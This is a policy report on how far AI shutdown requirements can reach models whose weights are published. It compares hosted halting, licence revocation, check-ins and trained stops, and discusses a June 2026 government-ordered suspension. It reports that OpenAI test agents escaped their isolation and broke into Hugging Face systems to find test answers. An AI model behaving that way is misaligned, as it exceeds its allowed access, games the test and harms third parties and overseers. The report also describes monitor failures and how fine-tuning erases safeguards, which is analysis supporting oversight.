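# What a Shutdown Requirement Can Mean for AI Models Whose Weights Have Been Released

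## What changes when a model's weights are released

Several laws and bills on advanced AI require that someone be able to shut a model down. How much this requirement can achieve depends on where the model's files are stored and who controls the machines that hold them.

A model of the kind behind today's chatbots is stored as a set of files containing numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model produces useful outputs. After that, anyone with the weights, standard software and a large enough computer can run the model, which engineers call "inference". Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but copying the finished files costs almost nothing.

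The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the developer or its partners control, and users send requests and receive outputs over a network. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude work this way. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Access varies within both categories. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels, from models that no outsider can use, through apps and programming interfaces, to full publication of weights, data and code. The step that matters for shutdown is the one at which outsiders can get copies of the weights.

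Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. The missing account matters to researchers who want to rebuild a model, but the weights are enough to run one.

A copy of a model, modified or not, is a derivative, and laws differ on how much change makes it a new model. The most common change is fine-tuning, which means training the model on more data to suit it to a task. Users also merge models, or store the weights at lower precision so the model fits on a smaller machine.

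### From one server to many machines

Amazon's model Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is a convenient one to follow, because Amazon both hosts it and gives it away.

Amazon hosts Ergo on Bedrock, its cloud service for running models. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do with a hosted model: monitor usage, limit how fast anyone uses it, spot unusual activity, cut a user off, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Amazon could stop Ergo on Bedrock by switching off the service, which would make every request fail.

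Amazon also put the weights on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models. TrustList's directory entry, *Ergo*, lists three versions, of 626 gigabytes, 1.17 terabytes and 2.22 terabytes. The smallest fits on an external drive from an electronics shop. Amazon or Hugging Face can take the page down, which would end downloads from that page but would not affect the copies people already have. Amazon presents this as the attraction. In its announcement, Amazon (2026) wrote that customers value open weights for the control they give, such as being able to use their own machines or adapt a model with their own data.

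Suppose a software company downloads Ergo, fine-tunes it on its own code and uploads the result under a new name. The company can stop its own service, and either it or Hugging Face can remove the upload. Amazon, the original developer, can ask them to act, but it may well not know about the upload, since the company didn't need its cooperation. Toh and Jain point out that public repositories hold millions of models, and that a substantial share of these are modified versions of a fairly small number of base releases. Each round of downloading, changing and re-uploading makes it harder to tell where a model came from.

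Finally, someone downloads the company's version onto a machine in a private office and unplugs the network cable. Only the person who holds this copy, or someone with physical or legal power over that person, can stop it.

How much control anyone keeps over a released model depends partly on where it runs. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three places a downloaded model may run: the user's own hardware, rented general-purpose cloud computers, and platforms that specialise in hosting models. The developer sees none of this activity by default. But operators of specialised platforms know which models they are running, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. A general cloud company can cut off a customer, but it is less likely to know what the customer is running.

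Ergo's files fit on a drive, but running the model at a useful speed takes a machine with several hundred gigabytes of memory, which few individuals own. Most running copies of a model this large are therefore probably in data centres, where there is an operator to contact. Small open-weight models can run on a laptop, so we can't assume that their copies have such an operator.

### Why nobody can wholly undo a release

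Once a model's weights are available for public download, Bengio and colleagues write, "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can still get it if anybody has stored a copy or hosted it elsewhere. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot guarantee that anybody installs a fix, whereas the host of a closed model can roll one out to everyone at once.

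The word "wholesale" limits Bengio and colleagues' claim to the full set of copies, whose number and location nobody knows. They do not claim that every individual copy is out of reach, and the Ergo example suggests that many can be reached.

This is one of the most widely agreed points in the open-weights debate. Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 that included people from Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and other organisations friendly to open release, wrote in 2024 that a developer can stop further access with the help of distribution channels but cannot revoke existing copies, and that users can pass weights directly to one another over the developer's objections. They disagree with advocates of restriction about how much harm follows. In their view, research had not yet shown, for most kinds of misuse, how much risk open models add beyond closed models and older tools such as web search.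 They also point out that developers regularly retire closed models, which prevents scientists who relied on them from repeating their experiments. For those scientists, a model that nobody can withdraw is an advantage. Toh and Jain start from the same facts and conclude that the most capable models should never be downloadable by the public.

A hosted model can end up in the same condition if someone steals its weights, because the developer can then shut down only the copies on its own servers. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of this kind, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

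### How far open-weight models trail the closed ones

People care whether anyone can stop open-weight models largely because these models are only months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap on a general index of model ability by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, stood at 368. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

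Other measurements give a similar or wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The figures Amazon published with Ergo show the same split. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. On Amazon's unpublished test of very long tasks, Ergo led the open-weight models with 20.5, while Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. Three months is therefore probably near the low end for difficult work. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

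Even on the longer estimates, an authority that halts a hosted model because of something it can do may find a downloadable model with much the same ability within a year. In some areas of concern, downloadable models already have the ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 finding that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

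### What a stop order needs in order to work

A stop order is an instruction from a developer, court or government that a model cease running. For it to work on a particular copy, three conditions must hold:

1. Someone can find the copy.
2. A signal can reach it.
3. Whatever receives the signal obeys it.

All three conditions are easy to meet on Bedrock because Amazon knows where its own servers are, has a connection to them and runs the software that responds.

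Copies of a model become harder to find as soon as the weights move. An investigator looking for the software company's version of Ergo must recognise it despite its new name and different weights. Even the three versions that Amazon published are different files, so a search for one exact file would miss the other two. The copy in the private office may have left no public trace.

A shutdown signal can be electronic, or it can be a letter, such as a court order. An unplugged machine can't receive an electronic signal, but its owner can still receive a court order if someone has the owner's name and address and the court has authority in that country. Because the two kinds of signal fail for different reasons, a technical shutdown mechanism and a legal one are poor substitutes for each other.

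Most of the technical difficulty lies in ensuring that a stop signal is obeyed. The person who holds a downloaded copy normally controls the computer and the software on it. If that software checks for a stop signal, the holder can disable the check unless the hardware prevents it. Training a model to comply with stop requests has the same weakness, because the holder can retrain it. If the signal goes to a person, obedience depends on whether the law binds them and on what they expect to happen if they ignore it.

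These conditions apply to each copy separately, so a stop order can work on most copies and fail on the rest. Whether that is enough depends on the reason for the order. If the model has a dangerous fault, most companies running it will want to stop, and an order that stops nine tenths of the running copies prevents most of the harm. If the order is meant to stop deliberate misuse, the people it targets are the ones who will ignore it.

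A further difficulty, which comes before all three conditions, is specifying which model the order covers. Safety tests are run on one particular set of weights, and Toh and Jain argue that the results do not carry over to derivatives, since a modified copy may have lost its safeguards or gained new tools. An order that names only the original could miss the version doing the damage, but extending it to every derivative would also halt thousands of harmless ones.

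### Pausing, ending access and deleting

"Shut down" can also mean three different things. Pausing a model stops inference but leaves the weights in place, so the operator can restart it in minutes. Ending access cuts off some or all users, though the developer may keep using the model internally. Deleting a model destroys its weight files, and is final only if every copy is destroyed.

The developer of a hosted model can choose among these, starting with a pause while it finds out what went wrong. After a release, it has fewer options. Amazon could pause Ergo on Bedrock, end every customer's access there and wipe its own disks, and the model would still be running elsewhere. Deleting its own copy could even make matters worse, because the developer would no longer have the original to compare with suspicious copies. A deletion requirement makes sense for weights that have never left the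 developer's control, but once weights are published, the most anyone can verify is that particular holders have deleted theirs.

### Five things that "shutdown" may mean

Lawmakers, engineers and critics have used the word "shutdown" for at least five arrangements. Two of them depend on cryptography or special hardware. In cryptographic licensing, the developer distributes a locked model that runs only with a key or signed permission. A hardware-level control can be a chip licence, a signed permission that a processor needs to work at full speed, whatever model it runs.

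| Meaning | Who acts | Which copies it reaches | What must be in place beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-hosted halting | The developer, or a partner that hosts the model for it | Only those on servers the developer or its partners control | A working off switch for the service, and contracts that bind the partners |
| Remote revocation | The developer | Downloaded copies that still check for permission; if the developer only ends the legal right to use the model, copies whose holders respect the licence | A check in the software that runs the model, or a licence term that allows revocation |
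| Cryptographic licensing | Whoever issues the keys | Copies that are still locked | A locked format and a key service, with no unlocked copy in circulation |
| Hardware-level controls | The chip maker, or a government working through it | Every model on the chips concerned, and none on other chips | Chips with the control built in, installed where people run models |
| Halting copies held by others | Courts, regulators, cloud companies, model-hosting platforms and the holders themselves | Copies whose holder or host someone can identify and compel or persuade | Legal authority, and records of who runs what |

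The timing in the last column is the hardest part to fix later. Governments can pass a law about other people's copies after a release, but they cannot recover records that nobody kept. Chip controls depend on which chips are in use, not on when a particular model was released. A developer that publishes plain weights cannot later add remote revocation or cryptographic licensing to them, because both rely on something that has to ship with the files.

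## Stopping a model on the developer's own servers

A developer that hosts a model can restrict it in many ways short of switching it off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew up an early list of the options at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A deployment correction is a restriction that a developer places on a model already in use, after discovering a danger that testing before release missed. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where companies plan for the breaches they fail to prevent. O'Brien and colleagues sorted the measures into five categories:

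1. User-based restrictions, such as blocking particular people or admitting only an approved list.
2. Access frequency limits, such as a cap on prompts per hour.
3. Capability or feature restrictions, such as filtering outputs or withdrawing the option to fine-tune the model.
4. Use case restrictions, such as forbidding high-stakes applications or cutting the model off from web browsing and other tools.
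5. Shutdown, which can mean pulling the model from the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, destroying it, or barring its return until an independent review approves.

Approved lists are in use today. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at launch.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to have the milder measures ready because a full shutdown breaks whatever customers have built on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone depended on either. Companies might hesitate longer to withdraw a model that many products rely on, especially if customers would leave for a less careful competitor.

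They limited their proposals to models that users reach through an interface the developer or a partner controls. They wrote that the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open-source models such as BLOOM and Llama 2. A downloaded copy doesn't send requests through the developer's servers, where the measures are applied.

### From alert to halt

A developer has to notice a problem before it can stop a model. It may learn of one through automated filters that scan requests and outputs, security logs, users, outside researchers, or the news. How far back it can look depends on the records it keeps. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it began storing that model's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect misuse. GitHub (2026) noted that the other Claude models in its coding assistant, Copilot, ran without such retention.

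Automated monitoring also misses a lot. Anthropic tested a monitor meant to detect sabotage by its own models. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the monitor missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write down in advance which events trigger a response and who has the authority to order it. They suggest automatic action where people would be too slow. They also point to Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the line halt production. In one of their examples, a company finds evidence that someone has used its model to design a dangerous pathogen. The company calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running for approved customers whose safety depends on it, and moves everyone else to the previous generation of the model until it has fixed the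 problem.

A developer can block the account of a customer who causes problems, throttle requests if the volume of use is too high, or disable a feature that is causing harm. If the fault is new, reverting to an older version can help. The developer would end inference only for dangers that none of these measures would contain. A large model runs across many machines, so, as Axios points out, there is no single plug to pull. The developer doesn't normally need one, because requests reach those machines through its own systems, which can refuse them.

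Switching off the public service does not stop the copies that cloud companies often serve to their own customers, or those that the developer's staff use for everyday work, testing and training other models. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that response plans cover any partner holding the weights. Two episodes in the summer of 2026 showed how such copies complicate a halt.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

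Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched both off three days later. Both run on the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, told officials it had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Officials spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

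Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order required Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 p.m., according to the log in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Axios reported that users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

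Anthropic cut off all users, although the letter did not demand a worldwide shutdown. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company did this because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A developer can sort users only by what it knows about them, and Anthropic's account records did not establish citizenship. Sorting is harder when people use the model through another company's product, because the developer may not know who they are.

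In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called the practical effect "a global kill switch". Rozenshtein thought the government was most likely relying on export regulations that treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The government had never before enforced such controls to limit access to an AI model. It is far from clear whether using a model over a network counts as an export. A control on the weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff but not ordinary users, who never receive the weights.

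David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the demonstration involved routine defensive work. It reported that every other model it tested could reproduce the most serious item in Amazon's report. One of those models was Kimi K2.7, an earlier release in Moonshot AI's open-weight series. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is correct, the suspension took hundreds of millions of people off a hosted model while anyone could still download a model with the ability that had prompted the suspension.

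Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, with the cloud partners to follow separately. While access was suspended, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. A blocked request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

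In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, Anthropic replaced the shutdown with a capability restriction and a partial return to an older version. It did not have this narrower measure ready on 12 June. A large part of the purpose of a temporary halt is to give the developer time to build such a measure, and this one gave Anthropic about two weeks.

### Partners and customers

Amazon had to carry out part of the halt itself. In a notice that Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) logs at 9:26 p.m. Eastern time, it told Bedrock customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. No customer held a copy of the weights, so revoking access only meant ending hosted use. GitHub suspended Fable 5 across Copilot the same day and kept the other Claude models running. These measures worked because a few large companies had contracts with Anthropic, knew exactly which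 model the request concerned and had strong reasons to comply.

Downstream customers had little warning. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) describes running sessions failing and new requests falling back to a weaker model. By contrast, when GitHub (2026) announced on 31 July that it would retire six other models, it gave a month's notice and named a replacement for each.

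A government acting on an urgent threat can't give a month's notice, but developers and customers can agree on a fallback beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues suggested falling back on an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators, depending on the work. They wanted contracts to require such plans and to let the developer impose corrections. They were mainly concerned about services where an interruption could injure people.

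The suspension also gave customers a reason to prefer models that nobody can withdraw. A week into it, Info-Tech Research Group told technology buyers that whether they could rely on having a model was now a more pressing question than whether it could do the work. Tom's Hardware observed that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, stayed available through the 18 days of export controls. Repeated sudden halts could therefore push some users towards downloadable models, which a later stop order would affect much less.

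### When OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran them as agents, which can use tools and take many steps on their own, with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped a test environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. About 700 agents took part over six days, according to an investigation by the research institute METR, covered in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

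OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May one of its teams saw agents getting online without permission, but the leaders who handled the later response did not grasp the significance. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July OpenAI took an affected internal system offline and rebuilt it, then resumed testing on 7 July. The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems ran from 11 to 13 July.

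Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own machines without knowing whose model the agents were using, or whether it was hosted or open-weight. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company closed the route in, removed the intruder's foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled stolen credentials. The company first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then got help from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model outside any developer's control, which it ran on its own computers.

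Hugging Face could not stop the models because they were running on OpenAI's computers. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The models remained active inside OpenAI's network until 19 July, when another alert led OpenAI to start halting the tests. OpenAI connected the alert to the break-in the next day.

Stopping an agent that has reached someone else's machines therefore involves two jobs. The developer can end inference, which stops new commands but does not remove programs already planted elsewhere or make stolen passwords useless. The owner of the affected machines can do both of those things, as OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with doing, but cannot prevent the model from trying again. With a hosted model, the two companies can each do their part once they find each other. If the same agents had run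 on a downloaded model on a stranger's computers, Hugging Face could still have done its part, but no developer could have ended inference.

Even inside OpenAI, the halt took several days. According to the company's technical report, staff had shut down all known work involving the research model's family and locked up the weights by 23 July. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model, including its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, that it had overlooked because hardly anyone was using it. OpenAI had never released the model, controlled the machines it ran on, and was carrying out a company-wide emergency response. A developer that cannot list all its own copies may leave some running after it believes it has stopped them all.

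### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that one of its most severe alerts is a false positive. The alerts come from automated monitors that read the written reasoning and actions of its advanced models during training and testing. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page security and research staff at any hour, who may end the experiment. If staff are notified and respond within these limits, up to an hour could pass between detection and the pause.

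The rule now requires responders to have a reason to let a run continue, rather than a reason to stop it. It might still not have changed the decision of 27 June, because the responders had an explanation. They knew that the activity came from a hacking test, and such tests produce alarming activity by design. O'Brien and colleagues class alerts from known, approved work as "benign positives", and a team that wrongly puts a dangerous alert in this class will let the run continue. OpenAI is also writing triggers for particular kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to get around a boundary, which should leave less to the judgement of whoever is on call.

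OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But it improved its monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate probably overstates the system's chances of catching an unfamiliar problem.

OpenAI is developing two more tools, one that would let responders find and halt test runs across the company and another that would end a run automatically if nobody responds to the alert. It eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". All of these measures depend on OpenAI seeing the model's reasoning and controlling the machines it runs on, so none of them would work on a downloaded copy.

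### When users can also download the model

Amazon could apply any of the five kinds of correction to Ergo on Bedrock, and the June suspension suggests that it could end every customer's access within hours. Fable customers had to switch to a different model on 12 June, but Ergo customers could set up the same model with another cloud company or on their own hardware. Halting Ergo on Bedrock would therefore be less effective, and less disruptive, than the Fable suspension was.

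A shutdown would help most with a fault that customers want to avoid, such as a tendency to delete files. Amazon could stop the model on Bedrock, tell every customer why and replace it with a repaired version. Many of those customers use a hosted service because they don't want to run a model themselves, so most would probably wait for the repair.

Blocking the Bedrock account of someone who deliberately misuses a model of Ergo's size still helps somewhat, because they must then find suitable hardware or rent it from another company, which may also notice the abuse. If the model is small, the block is little more than an inconvenience to them.

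A copy that nobody can stop may force a developer to shut down a different model. O'Brien and colleagues imagined a company whose hosted model is safe until another firm's model weights leak. People use the leaked model to devise attacks on the hosted model's filters faster than the company can repair the filters. The company cannot withdraw the leaked model, so it shuts down its own until it has built better defences.

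A developer's best chance of a complete halt comes before it publishes the weights. In July, OpenAI could lock away every copy it found of its research model because it had never released the model. A company that hosts a new model for some months before offering it for download would keep that option while the first serious problems emerge, but customers who want their own copy would have to wait.

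## Revoking a copy after it has been downloaded

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw every copy. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could retrain them to do harm "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". The smaller model is a download of about 14 gigabytes and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

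Revoking a copy can mean ending the holder's legal right to use it, or making it stop working even if the holder objects. A developer may be able to do the first but not the second. Meta, for example, can tell some users of its Llama models to delete them, but it cannot delete the files itself.

### What the licences let a developer end

Most popular open-weight models come with licences that leave the developer little or no power to end anyone's rights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 61.4% used permissive licences, which let anyone use, change and pass on a model under a few simple conditions. Apache 2.0 was the most common, with 223 models, followed by MIT with 63.

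Under the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), the developer grants a copyright licence that is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". Only the patent licence can end, and only for a holder who sues someone claiming that the work infringes a patent. Even that holder has no duty to delete anything. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, so it gave up the legal power to revoke downloaded copies as well as the technical means to do so.

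Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) allows Meta to end the agreement if the holder breaches any of its terms, and the holder must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has the same clause.

Meta can use this power only against a holder who has breached the agreement. If Meta discovered a dangerous fault in Llama 4, holders who had kept to the terms could continue using it. But the agreement also requires holders to obey applicable law, so if a government lawfully banned the model, anyone who kept running it would be in breach, and Meta could then terminate the agreement.

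It is also unclear how far the duty to delete extends to derivatives. Meta's termination clause covers the "Llama Materials", which include any portion of the model. But the agreement treats derivative works separately and gives people ownership of their modifications, so a company told to delete Llama 4 might argue that it could keep its own fine-tuned version. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which apply to earlier Gemma models, leave less room for this argument. On termination, the holder must delete all copies of Gemma and its derivatives, including other models trained on Gemma's outputs to imitate it.

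Google dropped these terms for its newest Gemma models. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Gemma 4 is under the Apache 2.0 license.

### What makes a holder comply

If Meta ended the licence of a software company that had built a product on Llama 4, the company would probably comply, because it has customers, lawyers and a reputation to protect. Meta would be much less likely to succeed with an anonymous user. It would first have to detect the breach, and Chae and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to do this. It would then have to identify the user. If the user claimed to have deleted the files, Meta could not easily check.

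Meta's remaining option would be to sue. Its agreement sends disputes to California courts, whose judgments may be hard to enforce against someone with no assets there. Meta might also lose. A copyright licence permits what copyright would otherwise forbid, and *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, because it requires a human author and an automated process produces the weights. If this is right, someone with a copy doesn't need the developer's permission under copyright law, so revoking that permission changes little. No court has settled the question.

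A developer could instead argue under contract law that the holder agreed to the terms. Some American courts will not enforce a contract against copying that copyright law permits. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who received the files from another user may never have done so. Meta has a stronger case against people who clicked "I Accept" before downloading than a developer has if it only links to its terms. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have generally been sceptical of linked terms that users had no clear notice of.

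When Henderson and Lemley wrote in December 2024, no developer had gone to court to enforce its terms of use, although some had suspended accounts on their own platforms. Developers had good opportunities to sue. The licences of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, almost universally prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent, yet many people used it to make such images. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the operators of websites that misused open models this way.

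The RAIL Initiative writes licences that restrict harmful uses of AI, and leaves enforcement to each developer's discretion. Its *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* page argues that the restrictions deter misuse even if nobody enforces them, because somebody always could. This is plausible for established companies. The page also concedes that the restrictions alone might not prevent misuse of openly released models.

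Legislators can strengthen a revocation by writing the duty to stop using the model into law. California did this in its AI Transparency Act of 2024, which requires AI systems to mark the content they generate. As Henderson and Lemley quote the act, a developer that learns a licensee has removed the marking function must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. This duty to stop comes from a statute, so it need not depend on whether anyone owns copyright in the weights. It is less clear how a developer would revoke a licence it had granted irrevocably.

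### Why a weights file cannot check for permission

When someone runs Ergo on their own machine, an inference program reads the weights from the disk, turns the user's prompt into numbers, carries out a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into text. An instruction to ask Amazon for permission first would have to be in this program, because the weights file contains no instructions for the computer.

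Amazon could supply a program that checks for permission, but it couldn't make people use it. Many inference programs can read the same files. Willison, for instance, ran a coding model built on Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 in LM Studio, a desktop program that neither Google nor Qwen's developer makes. Similarly, a streaming app can block a song after a subscription ends, but an ordinary audio file will play in any app that reads the format. To tie a model to one program, the developer has to encrypt the weights before release so that other programs can't read them.

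Some licences nevertheless reserve a right to intervene from a distance. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the original licence for Stable Diffusion, lets the developer update the model electronically, modify its output and restrict "remotely or otherwise" any use that breaks the licence. Google's terms for Gemma reserve a similar right to restrict use. Neither document specifies a mechanism for doing this to a file on somebody else's computer. Both also cover hosted versions of the models, which whoever runs the servers can easily restrict. For a downloaded copy, the developer has permission to intervene but would still have to build the technical means to do so.

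### Check-ins, expiry dates, updates and trained stops

A developer could try to build such a switch in several ways. With a check-in, the inference program contacts the developer's server from time to time and runs the model only if the server approves. The holder must use that program and stay connected. The developer learns who is running the model and when, and many people download a model to keep that private. If the server fails or the developer goes out of business, every copy that depends on the server stops working.

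With an expiry date, the program compares today's date with one set before release and stops running the model after that date. This needs no server, so it would work on a machine that never goes online, but the developer has to choose the date before it knows whether anything is wrong. A model set to expire in two years would keep running even if someone discovered a fault next month, and its expiry would stop harmless uses as well. If holders can renew their copies, they need some contact with the developer, so the scheme becomes an infrequent check-in.

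With mandatory updates, the developer publishes a repaired model and holders must replace the old one. The Stable Diffusion licence requires "reasonable efforts" to use the latest version. Willison (2024) found a similar duty in Google's original Gemma terms and disliked it, because one of the main benefits of running your own model is that nobody can change it and break prompts you have tested. Google's current terms for those models still allow Google to update them but no longer require holders to use the latest version. A holder who installs a new version still has the old one until they delete it.

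The developer could also train the model to stop answering when it receives a particular signal, such as a code phrase or a date. Unlike a check in the inference program, this behaviour is stored in the weights and is copied with them. But a model has no clock or internet connection of its own and processes only the input that a program gives it. On a private machine, the holder controls that input and can leave the signal out.

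The table applies the three conditions for a working stop order to each scheme.

| Scheme | Finding the copy | Getting the signal to it | Making it obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check-in | Copies identify themselves when they check in | Needs a network connection | Works while the holder keeps the program that checks |
| Expiry date | Not needed | Not needed, since the date is set before release | Works while the holder keeps the program and an accurate clock |
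| Mandatory update | Not needed if holders look for updates themselves | Needs a connection, or a holder who follows announcements | Works if the holder installs the update and stops using the old version |
| Stop trained into the weights | Not needed if the developer can publish the signal | Someone must put the signal into the model's input | Works until further training removes the behaviour |

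An expiry date and a trained stop don't require anyone to find the copies, which is an advantage when nobody knows how many exist. All four methods still depend on the holder's cooperation. They could work well for a company that wants to know when a model has become unsafe, but a simple notice from the developer might work almost as well.

Research on trained refusals gives some idea of how long a trained stop would last. A refusal is similar because the model can still answer but has learned not to. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026), of the AI company Reflection, trained six copies of a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) to refuse questions about film directors, using two methods. They then measured how much further training it took to undo the refusals. At their first check, after eight training steps, every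 copy refused at most a fifth of the questions and still gave mostly coherent answers.

People may also remove a safeguard without meaning to. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a leading method for suppressing dangerous knowledge in a finished model, and found that it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A trained stop might fail the same way. The software company that fine-tunes Ergo on its own code could erase the stop by accident, and would probably not find out until somebody tried to use it.

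### The comparison with a stolen phone

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and joint sponsor of a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, compares AI models with other machines that people can turn off. In his opinion article *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) wrote, "Your iPhone has one: if it's stolen, you can erase it remotely."

A phone is well suited to remote erasure. Apple can identify the device through the owner's account. Phones normally connect to the internet, so the erase command will usually arrive, though a thief can delay it by keeping the phone offline. Apple also makes the hardware and the operating system. The operating system carries out the command, and a thief cannot easily replace it. A plain weights file has no link to an account and no connection of its own, and it runs on whatever hardware and software the holder chooses. It is more like a photo that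 the phone's owner sent to friends before the theft, because erasing the phone does not delete the friends' copies.

The owner of a stolen phone can send a command to disable it, which works against someone who has no right to the device, and people buy phones partly for this protection. A developer revoking a downloaded model would instead be acting against the owner of the machine, who may have broken no rule. Many customers would avoid a model with this feature if a similar one were available without it.

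Lieu's main examples were OpenAI's agents and the June suspension of Anthropic's models. Both involved models on servers that the developer or its partners controlled, where it is reasonable to ask for a remote off switch. Lieu also mentioned recalls of food, toys and cars, which are a better guide to downloaded weights. A car recall depends on owners bringing in their cars, and most are willing to because they don't want to drive a dangerous car.

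### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

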